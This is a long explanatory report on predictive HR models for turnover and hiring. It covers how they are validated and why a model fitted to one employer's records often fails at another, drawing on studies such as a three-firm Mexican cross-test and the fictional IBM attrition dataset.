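# Predictive HR models trained on one company's data: whether they work at other employers, and how acting on them changes the outcomes they predict

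## What predictive HR models do and what it means for one to be valid

A predictive HR model is a rule, fitted to past employment records, that gives each applicant or employee a score for a future work outcome. The outcome, which personnel psychologists call the criterion, may be a resignation within the year, a stay beyond the trial period, a high performance rating or a promotion. Some models are formulas with a few weights, and others average the output of hundreds of decision trees. Many are fitted to a single employer's records, partly because privacy law and commercial secrecy keep employee data inside the firm that collected it, as Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *A Comprehensive Survey of Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Talent Analytics*.

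Psychologists have published research on selecting staff for about a century, but research on using machine learning to do it is recent. In *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning*, Campion (2025) dates the first such study in the leading journals to 2016 and counts nearly twenty since. Campion's impression is that some organisations adopted machine learning early and most are still waiting to decide.

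Survey figures on the adoption of predictive HR models are hard to interpret because they also count other tools. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) surveyed more than 6,000 managers in six countries. About 90 per cent of the American managers reported that their firms had software for evaluating workers, compared with 35 per cent in four European countries and 11 per cent in Japan. But the OECD included target-setting tools and performance leaderboards, so much of the software it counted may not make predictions. In HR.com's *State of People Analytics 2025-26* (2025), a sponsored survey of about 200 HR professionals, 25 per cent reported AI or machine-learning platforms.

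The evidence of scale is firmer in hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) draws on 4 million applications from 3 million people, all processed by one vendor's algorithms. The vendor was Pymetrics, according to Stanford University (2026), and the applications date from 2018 to 2022. Fortune (2026) reported 156 employers, mostly companies with annual revenue of $5 billion or more.

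### Building a model from one employer's records

In *A Comparison of Modern Machine Learning Methods for Applied Attrition Modeling*, Hess (2025) scored current staff at an American contact centre on their risk of resigning. In *Learning about Markets from Models*, Alidaee, Khanna and Koning (2026) scored job applicants for retention, using a separate model for each of three large employers in Mexico (a consumer-goods company, a coffeehouse chain and a clothing retailer).

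Building a model starts with choosing whose records to use, and from when. Hess kept people who had finished training and started paid work, and made a separate dataset for each month from April to October 2023, with up to 1,000 people in each. The inputs come from one month and the outcome from two months later. In May, the company would use April's figures to forecast June's resignations, which leaves it some time to recruit. The Mexican data cover 8,119 workers whom the three firms had hired by their usual methods. The workers answered a questionnaire, and the firms recorded who was still there after 90 days.

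The contact centre's inputs were mostly records from running the business: hours, earnings, attendance, phone calls, tenure and managers' performance scores. Hess added answers to monthly satisfaction surveys, about half of which were missing, and filled the gaps using data from the five most similar employees. People who answered fewer surveys resigned more often, so Hess also used the number of surveys answered as an input. Alidaee and colleagues had no work histories. They used 42 answers on a five-point scale, six for each of seven traits such as collaboration and rule adherence, plus a total for each trait. The models did not use age, gender or education.

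The criterion needs to be defined more carefully than it usually is. Hess counted only voluntary departures, so dismissed workers were recorded as not having resigned. In Mexico the criterion was employment beyond 90 days, so a dismissal in the second month counted the same as a resignation.

Fitting a model then means searching for the rule that best links inputs to known outcomes. Hess compared seven methods for doing this. Alidaee and colleagues compared five and settled on random forests, which average many decision trees, each grown on a random portion of the data. The fitted rule turns a new person's inputs into a probability, which the employer uses to make a decision. A contact centre might recruit replacements or try to keep the people at risk of leaving, while the Mexican employers joined the platform to screen applicants. Alidaee and colleagues could not see the platform's own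 models and fitted theirs to the same data. The firms know outcomes only for people they hired, a problem that statisticians call selective labels.

### Measuring how good the scores are

Suppose 1,000 people work for a company and 100 of them resign in a year. The base rate, the share of people who have the outcome, is 10 per cent. A rule that predicts "stays" for everybody is right 900 times, which makes it 90 per cent accurate, but it misses all 100 resignations the company wanted to predict.

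Hess's results come close to this. On average, 11 per cent of staff resigned each month. Elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks weak weights towards zero, was 89 per cent accurate but identified only 1 per cent of the leavers. XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors, was 85 per cent accurate and identified 21 per cent of them. Choosing the more accurate model would therefore have meant choosing elastic net, which was useless for identifying leavers.

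Hess also varied the cut-off above which XGBoost flags somebody as a likely leaver. At a predicted probability of 35 per cent the cases fell out as follows:

| | Resigned | Did not resign |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 57 | 174 |
| Not flagged | 170 | 1,624 |

The total number of flags, 231, was very close to the number of resignations, 227, so a manager who only needs to know how many replacements to hire could use it. The flags were much less accurate at identifying who would resign. A flagged person was about twice as likely to resign as the average employee, but three in four flagged people did not resign. That proportion depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all staff who leave. XGBoost flagged 25 per cent of leavers and about 10 per cent of everyone else. If 40 per cent of staff left, a little over 60 per cent of the people flagged by a model with those same two rates would be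 leavers.

AUC does not depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that a model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two leavers score 0.6 and 0.3, and three stayers score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the leaver has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. Hess's best average AUC was 0.70, from a random forest. Alidaee and colleagues report AUCs of 0.855, 0.891 and 0.914 for their three firms, where the base rates of staying were 35.8, 66.1 and 41.2 per cent.

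AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score in the example changes the probabilities but leaves AUC at 0.83. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed rates, so if 200 employees each have a score of 0.20, about 40 of them should leave. Hess's XGBoost scores are poorly calibrated. Of the 52 cases above the 90 per cent cut-off, 9 (17 per cent) ended in resignation. This is probably partly because Hess added synthetic leavers to the training data, a common remedy for a low base rate that tends to inflate the probabilities. Alidaee and colleagues rescaled their scores by Platt calibration, which fits a curve from raw outputs to observed outcomes without changing the ranking. Platt calibration could not have fully corrected Hess's contact-centre scores, because the ranking was also wrong at the top. Cases above the 50 per cent cut-off ended in resignation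 more often (26 per cent) than cases above the 90 per cent cut-off.

Personnel psychologists more often report a validity coefficient, the correlation between score and criterion. If 100 applicants are split evenly into high and low scorers, and 30 of the high scorers and 20 of the low scorers stay, the correlation is 0.20. If 35 and 15 stay, it is 0.40. According to Campion, mental ability tests typically have a correlation of 0.20 before statistical correction and 0.40 after it, and machine-learning tools have achieved comparable values. Such corrections usually account for unreliable performance ratings and for range restriction, the narrower spread of scores among people already selected.

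If half the people stay, and the scores of those who stay and those who leave follow bell curves of equal width, a correlation of 0.20 corresponds roughly to an AUC of 0.61, and 0.40 to 0.73. The Mexican results are far above both, which is surprising for models that use 42 questionnaire answers and is a reason to check how the researchers tested them.

They used cross-validation, as Hess did. A flexible model can match the records it was trained on almost perfectly by fitting their quirks, so its performance on those records is weak evidence of how well it predicts new cases. In the five-fold version, an analyst divides 1,000 records into five groups of 200, fits the model on 800, scores the other 200, and repeats this until every group has been scored. Each person's score then comes from a model that never used that person's outcome. Both studies also split the training data again to choose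 the model's settings, so the test cases didn't affect that choice either.

Cross-validation guards against overfitting, but not against a flaw that runs through all the records. In a pilot analysis for *WELD* (2025), a dataset of facial expressions from one workplace, a model of departures reached an AUC of 0.99 with inputs that included the days just before each person left. With inputs from the first 30 days only, the best AUC was 0.79, in a sample of just 27 people. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) observe in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that a random split of one dataset can leave the same artefact in both parts. Cross-validation therefore estimates local validity, meaning accuracy on new cases from the employer whose data trained the model.

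### Forecasts, traits and decisions

Mukundan and colleagues describe a hypothetical employer that wants to use a model of one-year retention to reject applicants automatically. The model has performed well among people hired through the old process, and managers describe a low score as evidence of poor diligence. The proposal combines claims about whether applicants would stay a year, how diligent they are and what rejecting them will achieve. Good evidence for the first claim does not establish the other two.

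The forecast claim is that low scorers leave sooner. AUC, calibration and cross-validation all help test this claim. The employer still has to define leaving, and in particular to distinguish resignations from dismissals and from hires who are still in their first year. It also needs some reason to think that a pattern found among past hires holds for all applicants.

The trait claim is much harder to support. Whether people stay depends on working conditions and on what other jobs are available, and in Hess's models tenure and pay mattered most. Alidaee and colleagues found that diligence, one of the seven traits in the Mexican questionnaire, was among those that contributed least to predicted retention, broadly across the three firms. A manager at one of those firms who took a low retention score as a sign of laziness would usually have been wrong.

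Mukundan and colleagues show that more data of the same kind cannot establish that a model's scores measure a hidden trait. Let o stand for everything on record, including outcomes, and z for the trait. Any theory of how the trait relates to the records, q(z | o), yields a joint distribution p(o)q(z | o), and every such distribution fits the records equally well. For example, low scorers could be careless, or they could be conscientious people with long commutes. Choosing between these theories requires extra assumptions or a different kind of evidence, such as a direct test of diligence.

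An employer doesn't seem to need a measure of diligence to forecast retention, and Mukundan and colleagues accept that an association can be useful for prediction without explaining anything. But an employer that relies on this argument has to stop citing diligence, including in the reasons it records for rejections, and defend rejecting people on expected retention alone.

The decision claim compares what happens when the employer acts with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the contact centre pays a bonus of 1,000 dollars to each of the 231 people it flagged. Of the 231,000 dollars it spends, 174,000 goes to people who would have stayed anyway. If the bonus changes the minds of one in five of the other 57, each resignation prevented costs about 20,000 dollars. If it changes nobody's mind, the money is wasted. The model's AUC is the same in both cases. A trial that paid the bonus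 to a random half of the flagged staff would show whether it prevents resignations, even if nobody understood why the scores worked. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of recruitment systems, Zhao and Wei (2026) similarly argue that a better result on a company's stored data is evidence about that prediction task but does not prove that hiring has improved.

Campion is more optimistic, and concludes that the evidence already supports using machine learning in selection, largely because the scores predict job performance at least as well as existing procedures do. This argument has some merit for hiring. An employer with ten vacancies has to choose ten people somehow, and choosing the highest-scoring applicants should improve results if the scores rank them correctly. But the ranking has to be correct for that particular workplace and stay correct once the employer relies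 on it.

A model built on one company's records may not work at an employer that contributed no training data, and its scores may not mean the same thing once people act on them. Alidaee and colleagues estimate Pr(Y = 1 | X = x, F = f), the probability that a worker with answers x stays at firm f. A high AUC at one firm does not establish what the same answers predict at another. A manager who stops training a worker predicted to leave may cause the resignation, while one who offers a raise may prevent it. Either way, the recorded outcome is no longer the one that would have occurred without the score.

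## Why a pattern learned at one employer can fail at another

An employer's records pair what it knows about each person, x, with that person's outcome, y. How common each pairing is at employer f depends on two things:

P_f(x, y) = P_f(x) × P_f(y | x)

P_f(x) describes the makeup of the workforce at employer f, such as how many people are new, well paid or highly rated. P_f(y | x) is the share of people there with record x who later leave, or have whatever other outcome the model predicts. A predictive HR model estimates P_f(y | x) from one employer's records.

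Machine-learning researchers call a difference in these distributions between two settings distribution shift. They have studied it mainly in images and text, and had paid little attention to tables of records, the form that most HR data take, when *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* appeared in 2023. Employers usually differ in several ways at once, but it helps to consider each difference separately because some are easy to correct and others make the model useless.

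### A different base rate

Suppose a model gives an employee a 20 per cent risk of leaving at an employer where 10 per cent of staff leave each year. A second employer, where 30 per cent leave, uses the same model. Suppose also that only the leaving rate differs, so leavers have the same mix of records at both employers, and so do stayers. This is usually called label shift.

The correction is easiest to calculate using odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 20 per cent risk is odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. The average odds at the first employer are 0.10/0.90, or 0.111, so this employee's record multiplies the odds by 2.25. That factor depends only on how common the record is among leavers compared with stayers, so it is the same at the second employer. The average odds there are 0.30/0.70, or 0.429. Multiplying them by 2.25 gives odds of about 0.96,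 or a risk of about 49 per cent.

The original score was far too low for the second employer, where this person is about as likely to leave as to stay. But the correction multiplies everyone's odds by 3.86, so the ranking and the AUC don't change. An employer that knows its own leaving rate can recalibrate the model without refitting it. If it only wants to talk to the 50 people at highest risk, it doesn't need to recalibrate.

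### A different mix of people

Two employers can also have a different mix of staff, even if similar staff behave the same way at both. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines this case, covariate shift, as a change in the distribution of inputs while P(y | x), the probability of an outcome given the inputs, stays the same.

A lower AUC at a new employer does not by itself show that a model's scores are wrong there. Suppose that at each of two employers, 40 per cent of first-year staff and 10 per cent of longer-serving staff leave each year, and that a model predicts exactly those rates. At the first employer, half the staff are in their first year, so 25 per cent of all staff leave and the AUC is 0.70. At the second, only a tenth are in their first year, so 13 per cent leave and the AUC is 0.62. The AUC is lower at the second employer because most staff there have the same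 score, so the scores separate leavers from stayers less well. Range restriction lowers accuracy figures for a similar reason.

The leaving rates also differ in this example, so it is easy to confuse with label shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that the two notions overlap, since a change in the share of each outcome usually changes the mix of inputs as well. If the second employer applied the base-rate correction here, it would turn a correct score of 40 per cent into an incorrect 23 per cent. Comparing the average score with the observed leaving rate would prevent this mistake. Both are 13 per cent in this example, so no correction is needed. Under label shift, the average score would be too low at the employer with more leavers.

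The problem is harder when the new employer has people unlike anyone in the training data. For example, a contact centre might have nobody with more than five years' service, while a water company has many people with twenty. A decision tree fitted at the contact centre gives a twenty-year employee the same score as an otherwise identical five-year employee, because it has no split on tenure above five years. The contact centre's records can't show whether that score is right. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that where two populations don't overlap, the usual measure of how much P(y | x), the probability of an outcome given the inputs, differs between them is ill-defined and can't be estimated from data.

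### A different relation between inputs and outcome

The most damaging difference between employers is in P(y | x), the probability of an outcome y given an employee's data x. Researchers call this concept shift. In an invented example, half the staff at both a consultancy and a water company have spent more than three years in their current role. The consultancy promotes people on a fixed timetable, after three years in a role. Anyone still in the same role after that has missed a promotion, and many of them leave. The water company has no timetable, and most people who have been in one role for a long time have settled there.

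| Time in role | Score from the consultancy's model | Left the consultancy | Left the water company |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than three years | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Three years or less | 10% | 10% | 40% |

The model's AUC is 0.70 at the consultancy and 0.30 at the water company, where it does worse than guessing. The average score and the leaving rate are both 25 per cent at each employer, so comparing averages would not reveal the problem. If the water company paid retention bonuses to people with high scores, the money would go to the half of its staff who were least likely to leave.

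Ordinary recalibration cannot fix this, because it cannot reverse the order of the scores. At best, it would give everybody a score of 25 per cent. Reversing the ranking would work here, but only because the model has a single input. If the model also used pay and attendance, and only the effect of time in role had reversed, inverting the total score would make the model wrong about pay and attendance. The water company would have to refit the model to its own outcomes.

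Alidaee and colleagues give a condition that separates the repairable cases from the rest. A ranking is portable if every employer's true probabilities have the form

m_f(x) = h_f(s(x))

where s(x) is one score common to all employers and h_f is a curve that always rises but can differ between them. Employers can then have different base rates, and risk can rise more steeply with the score at one than at another, but they all agree on who is at higher risk. A stricter version allows only the baseline α_f to differ:

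log-odds of m_f(x) = α_f + g(x)

The consultancy and the water company meet neither condition. Reversals also occur in real data, although they are rarely so clear. In the Mexican hiring data, people with higher scores for emotional control were more likely to stay at the clothing retailer but less likely to stay at the coffeehouse chain, at least in the middle of the score range.

### Different records under the same name

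Some apparent differences between workforces are differences in record-keeping, such as whether turnover includes dismissals (it did in the Mexican data but not in Hess's). Suppose a model trained on resignations predicts that people with good performance ratings are more likely to leave, because rival firms recruit them. A second employer's turnover data include dismissals, and most of the people counted had poor ratings. The relation between ratings and turnover will seem to have reversed, even if strong performers resign just as often at both places. An analyst can fix this quickly by separating the two kinds of exit if the second employer recorded why people left, but modelling can't reliably distinguish them without that record.

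Differences in the inputs cause similar problems. One employer may let managers give 4 out of 5 to a tenth of their staff, while another lets them give it to half. Employers may also differ on whether tenure restarts when somebody returns after a break. At a company that made satisfaction surveys compulsory, the number of surveys answered, one of Hess's inputs, would be nearly constant and so carry almost no information.

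These mismatches are formally a type of concept shift, since the recorded y relates differently to the recorded x. But it makes sense to look for them first, because they are easy to find and have nothing to do with how employees behave.

### What one employer's records leave out

Pay policy, management style and the local labour market all affect whether people leave, and within a single employer they barely vary. Let z stand for one of these conditions, and suppose the true log-odds of leaving are

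a + b·x + c·z + d·x·z

If z is the same for everyone in the data, an analyst can estimate only two numbers: a baseline, a + c·z, and a weight on x, b + d·z. Both depend on the employer's value of z. At an employer with a different z, the baseline can change, so the model may need recalibrating. The weight can also change, so the relation between x and the outcome can weaken or reverse. In the invented consultancy, z was the promotion timetable. It affected the weight on time in role, but the consultancy couldn't have discovered this from its own records because everyone there worked under a timetable.

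Some conditions do vary a little within an employer, and a model can pick them up through stand-in variables. Suppose people at site 7 leave more often because a better-paying warehouse has opened nearby. The records include site codes but nothing about rival warehouses, so the model assigns a higher risk to people at site 7. Postcodes, shift codes and managers' names can work in the same way. These inputs improve cross-validation scores because they do help to predict departures at that employer. At another company, site 7 is a different building or doesn't exist. An input that measured the condition directly, such as the gap between a site's wages and those of its nearest rival, would be more likely to work elsewhere.

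*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) analyses the effect of a hidden factor that differs between settings. If the factor affects the outcome only through the inputs, only the mix of people shifts. If it affects both the inputs and the outcome directly, the inputs, the base rate and the relation between inputs and outcome can all shift together. A tight local labour market plausibly affects both, since it raises wages and makes it easier to find another job.

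Pooling several employers' records can make the problem worse by producing a pattern that holds at none of them. Suppose that at an employer in a small town, 20 per cent of staff paid 15 dollars an hour leave, compared with 10 per cent of those paid 20 dollars. At an employer in a city with plenty of other jobs, 40 per cent of staff paid 25 dollars leave, compared with 30 per cent of those paid 30 dollars. In this example of Simpson's paradox, better-paid staff leave less often at each employer, but a line fitted to all four points slopes upward, so higher pay seems to make people leave.

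Reddy and colleagues produced the same pattern in simulated data, where an ordinary regression and three methods designed for distribution shift all got the direction of the relationship wrong. Adding summary statistics for each setting, such as the average and spread of its inputs, corrected the direction, and adding an input that tracked the hidden factor improved the predictions further. So stand-in variables help if they still track the same condition at the next employer, as a wage gap might but a site code will not.

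There is some direct evidence on how much these outside conditions matter for turnover. Liu and Ge (2025), in *Employee Turnover Prediction*, used public career profiles of 87,070 people at 753 companies, mostly in information technology, to predict who would move to another company within six months. They counted the moves between each pair of companies to work out which ones compete for the same staff. Each company's inputs then included the headcount, hiring and finances of its ten closest competitors. To capture contagion, the tendency of departures to prompt more departures, they added the characteristics of recent leavers whose job titles were most similar to the employee's own. They then removed each group of inputs in turn:

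| Inputs | AUC | Actual leavers among the 30 highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 0.704 | 24 |
| Without competitors | 0.700 | 18 |
| Without departed colleagues | 0.700 | 19 |
| Without the company's own size and finances | 0.694 | 14 |
| Without the person's career history, education and gender | 0.607 | 9 |

Liu and Ge conclude that every group contributes, but judging by AUC, competitors and departed colleagues seem to contribute very little to the ranking as a whole. The effect on the top 30 looks much larger, but that is only 30 of the 82,862 people in the test, and a few cases either way would change the result. Among the top 100, removing departed colleagues reduced the number of actual leavers only from 64 to 62, although removing competitors reduced it to 56.

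The competitor inputs are also the same for everyone at a company in a given month. A model trained on one company could therefore learn about them only from changes over time, and they could help rank two colleagues only by changing how much other inputs count. Most of the useful information came from individual histories, which is mildly encouraging for transfer to other employers. But Liu and Ge split their data by date, with the same companies in the training and test sets, so they did not test whether the model works at a company absent from the training data.

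### Employers that value the same skills differently

Economists have a reason to expect employers to differ even when their records are perfect. Older theory divided skills into general ones, useful anywhere, and firm-specific ones, useful at a single employer. In *Firm-Specific Human Capital*, a 2003 working paper published as a journal article in 2009, Lazear found it hard to think of convincing examples of important skills that only one firm could use. He proposed instead that all skills are general but that firms weight them differently. For example, a small Silicon Valley company that made tax software needed managers who knew some tax law, some economics and some Java programming. Many employers want one of these skills, but hardly any want all three in the same proportions.

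With two skills, A and B, a worker's potential earnings at firm i are

y_i = λ_i·A + (1 − λ_i)·B

where λ_i is the weight the firm puts on skill A. Suppose Ana has 8 units of A and 2 of B, while Luis has 3 of A and 6 of B. At a firm with λ = 0.8, Ana is worth 6.8 and Luis 3.6. At a firm with λ = 0.2, Ana is worth 3.2 and Luis 5.4. Both firms use both skills, and they disagree about who is better.

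A model of performance from one employer should still be useful at another, though weaker, because a worker who is better at both skills comes out ahead whatever the weights. Skills also tend to go together. If A and B have equal spreads and a correlation of 0.36, workers' values at the two firms in the example correlate at about 0.71. Even firms with nearly opposite priorities would therefore mostly agree about whom they want.

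Lazear's model suggests that models of retention should transfer less well than models of performance, although his theory was about wages and people leave jobs for many other reasons. In his model, a worker who moves from firm 1 to firm 2 loses (λ_1 − λ_2)(A − B), where λ is the weight a firm puts on skill A relative to skill B. Ana's A exceeds her B by 6. If the typical firm elsewhere has a λ of 0.5, she would lose 1.8 by leaving a firm with λ = 0.8 but gain 1.8 by leaving one with λ = 0.2, so the same skills would give her a reason to stay at the first firm and to quit the second.

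The best evidence that firms weight skills differently comes from Sweden, where nearly all men once took cognitive tests and a psychologist's interview for military service. *Firm Heterogeneity in Skill Returns* (Böhm, Esmkhani and Gallipoli, 2024) linked these scores to the earnings of about 1.1 million men at 26,000 firms. If firms rewarded skills equally, a firm that paid its low scorers 10 per cent above the going rate would do the same for its high scorers, and plotting one premium against the other would give a slope of 1. The slope was 0.66 for cognitive skills and 0.85 for noncognitive ones such as persistence and emotional stability, and Böhm and colleagues firmly rejected equal returns for both. Some firms paid up to 35 log points (about 42 per cent) more than others for similar skills. Firms that rewarded cognitive skill more were only slightly more likely to reward noncognitive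 skill more, so a single ranking of firms from "less demanding" to "more demanding" would miss much of the variation.

These are differences in pay, which isn't the same as performance or retention. Böhm and colleagues also measured each firm's returns relative to the average firm, so their results show that some firms reward a skill more than others do, but don't show that any firm penalises it. Firms with high returns to cognitive skills also invested more in research and had more intangible assets. This finding may be more useful to someone deciding whether to borrow a model, because it means some of the relevant differences between employers are visible from outside.

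### Telling real differences from small samples

A model can also fail at a second employer because it never worked well at the first. If it overfitted a small sample, it will also predict poorly for other staff at the first employer, so its accuracy on those staff is the first thing to check. If it is accurate for them but fails elsewhere, overfitting is unlikely to be the main reason.

Noise can be part of the reason two employers' models disagree about many individuals, even when each predicts well at its own employer. To find out how much disagreement noise alone would produce, an analyst can split one employer's records in half at random, fit a model to each half, and compare how the two models rank the same applicants. Alidaee and colleagues did this 100 times for each Mexican employer. The rankings from two halves of the same firm had average correlations between 0.38 and 0.45, whereas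 those from different firms had correlations slightly below zero. If anything, this test overstates the effect of noise, because each half-sample model had only half the data.

They also shuffled the firm labels 500 times, so that each "firm" became a random mixture of all three, and refitted the models each time. The average correlation between the shuffled firms was 0.26, and no shuffle produced one as low as the real figure of −0.08, so sampling noise cannot explain the disagreement.

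Neither test identifies the real difference between the firms. The same traits may matter differently at each firm, but the difference could also come from how the firms recorded departures or when they collected their data, since these three did so in different years. The split would also not remove an artefact in one firm's records, just as cross-validation does not. Checking how each firm produced its records, and repeating the comparison on people it hired later, would help to rule these out.

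Refitting the model on larger and larger samples from the first employer is another useful check. If its accuracy at the second employer keeps rising, small samples were at least part of the problem. If that accuracy levels off well below the model's accuracy at the first employer, more data of the same kind won't help. Departures at the second employer may be hard for any model to predict from those inputs, so it also helps to compare the model with one fitted to that employer's own records.

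Small samples can distort the test of a model as well as the model itself. If the true validity coefficient is 0.20, a test on 100 people will often give a result anywhere from 0.00 to 0.38. One employer could then report that a model was useless and another that it was excellent, even though it worked equally well at both. This possibility is central to an old dispute in personnel psychology. Situational specificity is the view that a selection tool's validity truly differs between workplaces, while validity generalisation is the view that most of the differences come from small samples and measurement faults.

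With results from enough employers, researchers can estimate how much of the variation is real. Suppose ten employers each test the same model on 100 people. If the true coefficient were 0.20 everywhere, chance alone would give their results a standard deviation of about 0.10. An observed standard deviation of about 0.10 would therefore give no sign of real differences. If the observed standard deviation were 0.20, the variance would be 0.04. Subtracting the 0.01 due to chance leaves about 0.03, so the true coefficients would have a standard deviation of roughly 0.17. The model would then be close to useless at some employers and nearly twice as accurate as the average at others.

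## A test of three employers' models on one another's workers

Estimating how much a model's accuracy varies between employers requires testing it at several of them, but researchers have rarely tested one at even two. Liu and Ge found that earlier turnover studies either covered only one firm or counted the flow of staff between firms. Few had tried to predict individual departures across several firms. Companies keep their staff records private, so many researchers use a public dataset instead.

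### The public file behind many turnover studies

The file has 1,470 rows, each giving details about one person, such as age, pay, overtime and job satisfaction, and whether that person left. In total, 237 people left. *Predicting Employee Turnover Using Machine Learning Techniques* (Benabou, Touhami and Sabri, 2025) lists 14 earlier studies in a table. Eleven of them used this file, and they reported accuracies from 81 to 98 per cent.

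None of these employees exist. tidymodels' *Job attrition*, which documents a copy of the file for R programmers, quotes IBM's description of it as "a fictional data set created by IBM data scientists". *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) also lists it as fictional. Other papers treat the rows as real employees. *Can Large Language Model Predict Employee Attrition?* (2024) describes each row as "representing a unique employee", and Benabou and colleagues recommend two algorithms to HR managers because those algorithms performed well on the file.

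A score on this file can show that an analyst's code runs, or that one algorithm recovers the patterns IBM put there better than another. It can't measure local validity or provide evidence about transfer, because there is no employer whose next leavers the model could predict. The spread from 81 to 98 per cent must come from the analysts' choices, since the rows and outcomes are the same every time.

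The file gives shaky results even for comparing algorithms. Benabou and colleagues tested nine algorithms on a random fifth of the rows, about 294. Logistic regression came first with 87.7 per cent accuracy, classifying two more rows correctly than the runner-up. Predicting that everybody stays would have scored about 84 per cent. They also report an AUC of 0.135 for a support vector machine that was 87 per cent accurate. An AUC that far below 0.5 usually means that somebody has read the scores in reverse. Reversing them would give an AUC of 0.865, the highest of the nine.

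Studies of real staff usually cover one employer, as with Hess's at the contact centre and that of Manafi, Pattarin and colleagues (2025) at an Italian financial corporation. Even a study with many employers' records may not test whether a model works at an employer it wasn't trained on. Mazo, Nogueira Júnior and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Employee Turnover Using Personality Assessment*, used data from the client companies of a Brazilian HR platform. The smaller clients had too few records for separate models, so the researchers sorted the companies into six groups, mainly by turnover, and trained a model for each group. Their best models identified between 69 and 84 per cent of leavers, but only 30 to 46 per cent of the people flagged did leave.

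Mazo and colleagues report results for each group of companies but none for a company left out of the training data, so a new client could not tell from them how well the model would work for its own workers. Grouping companies by turnover gives those in each group similar base rates, which are the easiest difference to correct. It does not ensure that the same sort of person is at risk of leaving each company.

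### One questionnaire at three employers

Alidaee and colleagues (November 2026) tested models on employers whose data had not been used to train them. The three Mexican employers were among the hiring platform's largest clients and used its standard questionnaire, which a WhatsApp chatbot administers. Workers say how far they agree with statements about, for example, staying calm when a colleague treats them badly. All 42 questions and the definition of the outcome are the same at the three firms, which removes many of the mismatches in record-keeping that can make a model seem to fail.

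The 8,119 workers with known outcomes joined before their employers began screening with the platform, so their scores could not have affected whether they got the job or how managers treated them. If a model fails at another employer, the failure has some other cause.

The consumer-goods firm employed 1,682 of these workers, mostly in jobs moving goods from the warehouse to customers. Four in five were men, and their average age was 33. The coffeehouse chain employed 3,123 and the clothing retailer 3,314. At both, a little over half the workers were women, the average age was about 25, and nine in ten had finished high school, compared with six in ten at the consumer-goods firm.

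Alidaee and colleagues fitted a random forest to each firm's workers and then used it to score the workers at the other two. They could check these scores against what actually happened. The AUCs were as follows:

| Model trained at | Consumer-goods firm's workers | Coffeehouse chain's workers | Clothing retailer's workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer-goods firm | 0.855 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| Coffeehouse chain | 0.485 | 0.891 | 0.473 |
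| Clothing retailer | 0.494 | 0.514 | 0.914 |

The figures on the diagonal come from cross-validation within each firm. At the other two employers, every model did about as well as guessing. Five of the six 95 per cent confidence intervals include 0.50. The coffeehouse model did slightly worse than guessing at the clothing retailer, with an interval from 0.453 to 0.493. This result is weak evidence of a real difference, because with six independent intervals there is about a one in four chance that at least one misses 0.50 by luck.

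Small samples can't explain the failures, because the tests included thousands of workers, enough to easily detect a moderately useful model. The highest upper limit of the six intervals is 0.536, which corresponds to a validity coefficient of roughly 0.06 if half the workers stay.

Obvious differences between the workforces, such as those between male warehouse workers in their thirties and young women serving coffee, don't explain the failures either. The coffeehouse chain and the clothing retailer hired people of similar age, sex and education, largely for retail work, and their models failed on each other's workers just as completely.

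### A common ranking and a common profile

The AUC table covers only workers whose outcomes the firms had recorded. Alidaee and colleagues also ran all three models, without using outcomes, on a larger set of 172,242 later applications submitted to the same firms between 2020 and 2025. This comparison can show whether the models rate the same people similarly, but not which model is right.

Their two conditions for transfer matter for different decisions. An employer with 50 vacancies needs only a common ranking, m_f(x) = h_f(s(x)), because it can hire the 50 highest scorers without knowing anyone's exact probability of staying. The stricter condition, a common profile with firm baselines, logit m_f(x) = α_f + g(x), matters to a platform that sends each applicant to the firm where they are most likely to stay, because it has to compare probabilities across firms.

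The three models' rankings of the 172,242 applications were weakly and negatively correlated. The rank correlation was −0.067 between the consumer-goods firm and the coffeehouse chain, −0.078 between the consumer-goods firm and the clothing retailer, and −0.106 between the coffeehouse chain and the clothing retailer. If the firms had a common ranking, the correlations would be strongly positive, and perfect without estimation error. From the bottom to the top of the consumer-goods firm's ranking, the average position in the coffeehouse chain's ranking stays between the 47th and 55th percentiles, so a coffeehouse manager who used the consumer-goods firm's shortlist would have done about as well picking names at random, as judged by the coffeehouse chain's own model.

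To test for a common profile, Alidaee and colleagues subtracted each applicant's predicted retention at the firm where that person applied from the highest of the three models' predictions. The gap is zero for applicants who applied to the firm with the highest prediction. It averaged 21.8 percentage points and was more than 20 for nearly half the applications.

Some of this gap arises only because the coffeehouse chain kept 66 per cent of its new workers for 90 days and the consumer-goods firm kept 36 per cent, so the coffeehouse model gives nearly anyone a higher chance of staying. To remove that effect, the researchers shifted each model's log-odds by a constant so that all three had the same average prediction.

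In an invented example, the consumer-goods model gives two applicants each a 40 per cent chance of staying, while the coffeehouse model gives the first 70 per cent and the second 90. The shift matches the models' averages by multiplying the consumer-goods odds by 1.65 and the coffeehouse odds by 0.45. Both applicants then have a 52 per cent chance at the consumer-goods firm, while at the coffeehouse chain the first has 51 per cent and the second 80. The shift nearly closes the first applicant's gap, which came entirely from the baselines, but leaves the second with a gap of 28 points, because the two models score that person's answers differently.

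In the real data, equalising the baselines reduced the average gap from 21.8 points to 15.1, so baselines account for about 30 per cent of the original gap. The remaining gap was largest, at 19.9 points, among the fifth of applicants who described themselves most favourably.

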